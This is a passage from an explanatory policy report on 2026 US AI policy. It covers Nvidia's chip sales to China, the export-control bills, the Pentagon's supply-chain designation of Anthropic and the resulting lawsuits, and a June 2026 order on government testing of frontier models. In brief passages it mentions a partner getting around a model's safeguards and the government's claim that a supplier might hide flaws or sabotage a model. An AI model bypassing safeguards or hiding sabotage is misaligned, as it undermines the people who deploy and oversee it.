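Huang's main argument was that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. AI developers write software for particular chips, and most of them use Nvidia's. If Nvidia left, he argued, Chinese developers would write for Huawei's chips, and Huawei would have the revenue to improve them and eventually sell them abroad. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made a similar case inside the White House, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

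The opposing argument is that computing power is the main advantage the United States has in AI. China has capable researchers and plenty of electricity, but export controls on chipmaking machines keep it from making enough advanced chips. Selling it H200s makes up for the shortage. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, was among those who publicly urged the administration to restrict even the H20. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. (His company competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well.)

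The strongest opposition came from Trump's cabinet. Trump had suggested that he might discuss Blackwell chips with China's president, Xi Jinping, when they met in South Korea in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, trade representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick all advised against allowing the sales, and Trump did not raise the subject. Lutnick apparently favored selling the H20 but not Blackwell chips.

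The effect of the sales depends largely on whether production or demand limits Chinese chipmakers. If they already sell everything they can make, each imported H200 adds to China's total computing power and does little to hold Huawei back. If they are short of customers, imports might slow their growth, as Huang argued. In 2026, Beijing restricted imports while its own companies were short of computing power, evidently because it believed that Nvidia's chips would weaken demand for domestic ones. This supports Huang's view of how dependence works, but it also shows that the United States can't keep China dependent just by offering to sell, because Beijing can refuse.

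The restrictions may also have been less effective than the hawks hoped. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell in China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, suggested that some of this training may have happened in data centers outside the country.

### How much Nvidia's access mattered

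Huang could reach Trump directly but did not always get what he wanted. In early April 2025 he attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and NPR reported soon afterward that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. The government imposed the restriction anyway. Huang met Trump again in July, a few days before the government reversed the restriction. In August Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

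Trade negotiations with China are the main rival explanation for the July decision. China had cut off exports of rare earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and Lutnick said the H20 licenses were part of the deal to restore the supply. Trump might have made that concession without any lobbying from Nvidia.

The evidence that Nvidia influenced Trump is stronger for the H200. Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025, five days before the announcement, after months of lobbying. Nvidia succeeded even though Trump had just accepted his advisers' security objections to Blackwell sales and many members of both parties in Congress opposed selling to China. Its success was partial, since Trump chose a chip one generation behind the best. The October summit with Xi makes Nvidia's influence harder to judge in this case too, because Trump had his own reasons to offer China something.

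Trump's support for Huang survived the scandal. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that Trump had called him twice during his absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. But this support evidently did not protect Nvidia from an expensive decision. During the same absence, the administration issued the November rule, which the investment bank Jefferies estimated could cost the company between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue the next year.

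### The bills in Congress

Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts) led the first serious attempt to limit the sales by law. Their GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but congressional leaders left it out of the final text that December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against the act with White House backing. Banks later said that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop him.

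Support for controls extended beyond a few hawks. In January 2026 the House passed a bill on remote access to chips by 369 votes to 22, and Mast's committee approved his AI Overwatch Act by 42 to 2. The Senate did not take up either bill at the time. In September, Senate Democrats led by Chuck Schumer publicly pressed Trump on the controls as he prepared to meet Xi again (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

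The obstacle in the Senate weakened after Huang's resignation. On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's account). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to add three of them to the defense bill for 2027:

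- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would make Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by foreign firms such as ASML of the Netherlands, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China into a license requirement.

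As of 6 December, neither chamber had voted on the final defense bill. The ban covers only chips stronger than the H200, so it would stop Trump from offering Blackwell to Xi but would not undo his H200 decision. Congress would, however, gain a chance to block future H200 licenses. To block the ban, Trump would have to veto the whole bill.

Public opinion probably made the senators' choice easier. The Ronald Reagan Institute's annual defense survey, published on the day of the hearing, found that 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). But there is little sign that voters caused the change in December. The bills' sponsors had wanted controls for more than a year, and the biggest change was in Nvidia's standing in Congress.

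### Could the government enforce a stricter policy?

The government needs little capacity to stop Nvidia's direct sales. The company is large, American and easy to punish, and it stopped selling the H20 as soon as the government told it to. A complete ban would be simpler to administer than the January rule, which requires officials to assess buyers and check that conditions are met.

Smuggling is much harder to stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 staff in 2025 and a budget of about $191 million. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, but Congress provided about $235 million, roughly a tenth of what Nvidia earned from licensed China sales in one quarter. The bureau had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, who check whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. One of them covered Southeast Asia and Australia, although Singapore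 and Malaysia are among the main suspected routes for smuggled chips.

Prosecutors have brought some substantial chip export cases. On the day Trump approved the H200, the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A month earlier, it had charged four people in Florida over 400 older A100 chips that reached China and further shipments that agents stopped. In the largest case, in March 2026, prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They allege that the group diverted at least $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 and used dummy servers to fool auditors.

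These cases probably cover a small part of the trade. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody counts the chips after they leave the seller. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. At the December 2026 hearing he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said Nvidia had complied with the controls.

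Lawmakers are now asking how much of the problem was due to unwillingness rather than a shortage of inspectors. Senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company where the woman at the center of the scandal had been an executive. Warren said a main question was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mast's committee alleges that some of Nvidia's license applications relied on intermediaries that may be smuggling fronts (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*). The Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

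The Chip Security Act would have chips do some of the inspectors' work. A chip could, for example, exchange timed signals with a known server, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. But the version that Mast's committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it accept periodic audits instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that smugglers could move chips before a scheduled visit. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest this worry is realistic. Nvidia has said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software, which the US government could use for audits.

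Enforcing the November rule will take even more capacity, because the bureau must find out who rents computing power in data centers around the world and whether the customer's parent company is Chinese. Foreign operators hold most of that information, and a customer can conceal its identity by renting through a subsidiary. The government can punish an operator by cutting off its supply of new chips, which is a serious threat to a growing company, but it first has to discover the violation.

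## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. No other American company had received that designation as of September 2026, according to the entry for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* in Clearinghouse's database of court cases.

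### What the two sides disagreed about

Much of what is known about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

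Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against his policy.

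The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides still disagreed about how much the law already forbids. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and a contract for all lawful uses would presumably allow that.

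His objection to autonomous weapons was narrower. He accepted that weapons which select and attack targets without a human might one day be critical to national defense, but argued that current AI models were too unreliable to run them.

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and commanders would find it hard to plan around different rules from each supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, complained that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time. Thayer (2026) made a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that the military faces uncertainty in its operations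 when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the company for offering them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law on industrial supply that Biden had used for his reporting rules, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits.

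Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He noted that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defense.

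Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury announced its own cutoff the following Monday, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He also wrote that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. OpenAI benefited from the dispute, but that is not evidence that OpenAI caused it. The Pentagon had been demanding the same clause for months, and nothing in Lin's account suggests that OpenAI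 asked officials to exclude Anthropic.

Michael wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, after the announcement. Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

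### The California case

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, with an appeal to the Ninth Circuit | D.C. Circuit |
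| Basis of the designation | Section 3252 of the defense code | The 2018 supply-chain act |
| Early ruling | 26 March: measures blocked | 8 April: request for a stay denied |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |
| Latest reported state | Appeal open in October | Request for a rehearing pending in November |

Lin based her August ruling first on the First Amendment, which bars officials from punishing people for protected speech. She relied heavily on the officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

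The government replied that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years and that it acted only when he refused its terms. He refused the terms and criticized them publicly in the same statement, so the timing does not show which of the two prompted the government to act. Hegseth's threat, made two days earlier and tied to the contract, gives the government's account some support. Michael's memo is better evidence of retaliation, because he would have had little reason to cite the company's behavior in the press if the contract terms alone had worried him.

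Lin also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by giving the company no notice of its reasons and no chance to answer them before acting. A hearing might well have helped the Pentagon too, by letting Anthropic respond to Michael's warning that it could disable Claude or change the model's behavior during a military operation. According to undisputed evidence, the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, and can only offer a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use.

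During the case, the government dropped Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on motive, the idea that a supplier that strongly objects to some military uses might be more tempted to interfere with them. The argument is not absurd, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere or planned to.

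Lin's remaining grounds concerned the statute and how Hegseth had used it:

- Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as meaning covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms.
- Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He asserted that none were available but gave no explanation.
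- Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.
- The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

Lin found that the official reasons were a pretext and set aside the designation, the ban on contractors and the cutoffs that several agencies had ordered. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

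### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, declining in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. But they acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to the law firm Jones Walker, and asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

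Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the May hearing that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it. The panel ruled against Anthropic on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 act (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion). Katsas held that weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and rejected Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not fit the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

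The two courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The 2018 act covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, whereas Section 3252 requires an adversary. But the larger difference was in how much the judges trusted the Pentagon's prediction. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models and found none. The majority in Washington gave Hegseth much more room to act on a risk that might never occur.

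On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

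For now, the rulings seem to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but not enforce Hegseth's wider boycott. After Lin's August ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). He evidently meant the designation under the 2018 act, which her ruling did not cover. The government can now cite the D.C. Circuit's reasoning before the Ninth Circuit, which could still overturn Lin's decision.

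### Procurement as a means of coercion

The government moved against Anthropic much faster than it has carried out most of its AI policy. Commerce had not published its condition on broadband money a year after Trump ordered it, but agencies were cutting off Claude within hours of his post. They needed no new law, extra staff or technical tests. Michael's mistaken account of how Claude works shows that the government can punish an AI company without understanding its product very well.

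Anthropic stood to lose suppliers as well as direct sales to the government. Its court filings list Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, and both are military contractors that supply it with computing power. To follow Hegseth's post literally, they would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic or give up their defense work. A company that sells nothing to the government could be vulnerable in the same way if it depends on suppliers that do.

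More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had reason to stress the harm. On 5 March it had told customers that the letter itself left the vast majority of them unaffected (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). The government later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force by then.

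The courts limited the damage considerably, but Lin issued her injunction 27 days after Trump's post, and a smaller company might have lost its main customers or investors in that time. The courts also gave Anthropic no way to keep the Pentagon as a customer. The government can usually choose its suppliers freely, so a quiet refusal to renew contracts would have been much harder to challenge than a public boycott.

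The government's need for Claude also limited what it could do. Hegseth banned contractors from dealing with Anthropic but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 7 April Anthropic announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos around the same time, even though it is part of the Pentagon. The injunction made such work legally easier, but it did not require any agency to use Mythos.

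This dependence gives a company bargaining power only while its models are clearly better than the alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI's deal followed within days.

Despite the pressure, Anthropic had not given up either limit by the time of Lin's August ruling. The pressure may have had more effect on other companies. Technology trade groups told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. In Washington, former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs for Anthropic. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the government, by Thayer. The briefs for Anthropic did not persuade the administration to withdraw the designation, and an AI company negotiating with the Pentagon now has to consider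 the possible consequences of a similar refusal.

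## The June 2026 order on testing models before release

While the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off, other parts of the administration grew alarmed about what the company's newest model could do. Within two months, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited AI developers to show the government their strongest models before release. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) called this "a notable departure" for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI development.

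### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Its internal tests had shown that Mythos could find hidden software vulnerabilities faster and in greater numbers than any existing tool or human team, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic first gave the model to a small group of vetted companies so they could use it to find and fix flaws. The worry was that hackers would soon have something similar. A bank has to fix nearly all of its serious flaws because an attacker may need only one.

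On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported. The president's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, confirmed the meeting on Fox News (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

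Most of the early evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for building powerful models, though it gave up sales by holding the model back. The government soon had its own experience with Mythos through the NSA.

Mythos probably changed federal policy. Until April the administration had shown little interest in testing models before release, but by early May it was drafting an order on the subject. Voters, including Republicans, were also growing more hostile to AI, but that would better explain rules on jobs or children than a test of hacking ability.

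### How the order got weaker

The New York Times reported that White House officials described some early plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late April (summarized in Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026)). One proposal was a government review of new models. Officials disagreed about how strict it should be, and some wanted the government to see models first but not be able to block them (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)). Hassett went further in public, saying on 6 May that future models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", which companies can't sell until the agency approves it (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)).

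The draft order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days. It included nothing like the approval process for drugs, and it explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press noted.

Trump called off the signing within hours of the planned ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had all spoken to him since the previous evening. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026)). Trump himself said he was concerned that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Semafor, the callers had allies among officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's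 office.

The industry was divided. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored voluntary vetting. Some people in the industry had narrower complaints. One asked why the Treasury would lead on software vulnerabilities, which CISA and NIST usually handle. Another concern was that a 90-day review might stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

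The order Trump signed on 2 June kept the Treasury's leading role but cut the window from 90 days to 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considered the shorter window the only substantive change. The callers can therefore claim credit for a twelve-day delay and the shorter window, but not for the decision to rule out licensing, which was already in the May draft. Arguments within the administration had probably settled that earlier. The shorter window made little legal difference, since a developer could have offered less than 90 days, or nothing at all.

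### How the order works

The main provisions are in Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register. For a developer that chooses to take part, they set out this process:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides on the basis of the classified tests, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon.
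2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before providing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.
4. The developer releases the model to the public whenever it likes.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although some accounts describe it as a waiting period before public release. Public release may come much later if the partners need time to fix their systems, or soon afterward if the developer is in a hurry.

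The classified tests measure only "advanced cyber capabilities", so they would apparently not cover a model that was very good at helping someone design a biological weapon but poor at hacking. The Commerce Department's testing center handles that risk, and in May it extended its own voluntary agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

If the NSA concluded that a new model could shut down a power grid, the order would give it no authority to delay the release or make the developer change the model. Officials could ask the company to wait, or they could look for another law that would let them act.

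Developers also take a risk when they let outsiders examine an unreleased model. A thief who copied its weights could run it without safeguards, and an official could leak trade secrets to a competitor. The order therefore subjects government access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and disclosure, but leaves the details to the framework.

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the classified tests and design the framework. Most of the order's other tasks concerned defending computer systems and had a 30-day deadline. For example, CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

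The Treasury had the same 30 days to form its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline. It relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged" (Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, 2026). In August the Senate voted to extend the law, but only to 11 December.

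### What happened before the framework was ready

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the export-control letter that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued over the framework, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

The two sides disagreed about whether the danger was serious. Sacks said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

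Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticized the administration for bypassing its own voluntary process and using a faster, less accountable power. The criticism is only partly fair, because the framework did not exist yet and Fable was already on the market, so a procedure for testing unreleased models would not have applied. But after the letter, every developer could see what might happen if it turned down an informal request.

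Later that month, two White House offices made such a request of OpenAI, asking it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI agreed, but said in a blog post that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems (Cybersecurity Dive).

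The Commerce center then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Fortune (2026)). OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited release. It had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June, so the process probably took about a month. This suggests a 30-day window can work for a company that cooperates closely, though GPT-5.6 is only one case.

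Officials and others involved disagreed about whether OpenAI had needed permission. A source told Axios in June that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. In July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and a White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted." The law did not require permission, but OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose two products in an evening and may not have felt free to refuse.

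### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

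Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model (one its developer does not publish for others to download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, models would stay in high-security environments, fewer employees could use them, and logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

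The reported definition differs from the order in two ways. "National security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking, so reviewers might look at more than the order's tests measure. The order also did not exclude open models, which anyone can download and run, but the framework reportedly does, and it specifies that nothing in it restricts an open model after release.

Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can fix or withdraw a closed model if someone finds a dangerous flaw, but it cannot recall copies of an open one, so testing before release matters more for open models. The administration may have agreed, since The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

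The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it does not seem to have appeared since. In August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents at the end of October.

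Neither the government nor any developer appears to have publicly named a model that has gone through the framework. Protect Democracy told the court in September that new models were going through it, but did not name any. The best-documented similar review was of GPT-5.6, which came out three weeks before the framework was finished.

### The argument over secrecy

Defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and noted that the framework will keep changing with the technology. National security is a good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. If the NSA published them, developers could train their models to get a particular result, and foreign governments could learn which attacks worry American officials most.

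The case for keeping the framework secret is much weaker than the case for classifying the tests. The order classifies only the tests, and a White House official acknowledged that the framework is unclassified but added that "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, agreed that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Companies have already seen the framework, so the secrecy mainly affects people outside the industry and smaller firms within it. The argument that the framework keeps changing isn't very persuasive either, since agencies often publish rules and revise them later.

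The secrecy has critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a longtime opponent of AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy.

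Secrecy also tends to favor large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big developers had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. A start-up cannot easily plan a release around rules it has not seen. According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about, which would defeat its purpose.

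The biggest drawback may be that outsiders can't judge the results. Protect Democracy argues that an administration with a record of retaliating against AI companies should not expect the public to trust it blindly. The problem would exist even under a more trusted government, because outsiders can't tell whether officials who say a model passed review had experts attack it for a month or spend an afternoon reading the developer's own report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept the outputs of advanced AI on "institutional faith". The government could ease this concern without publishing the tests, for example by reporting how many models it had examined, for how long, and whether developers had fixed the problems it found.

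### Voluntary or mandatory access

A voluntary system was much easier to set up than a mandatory one, because Trump didn't need a new law and could start with companies that were already letting the Commerce center test their models. Cooperation also improves the tests, because a developer knows its model's weaknesses and can help testers find them. A company that is forced to allow testing may do no more than the law requires.

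The obvious weakness is that developers can refuse testing. The companies most likely to refuse may be the ones that most need it, such as a firm short of money that has cut corners on safety to catch up with competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, supported the idea from the start.

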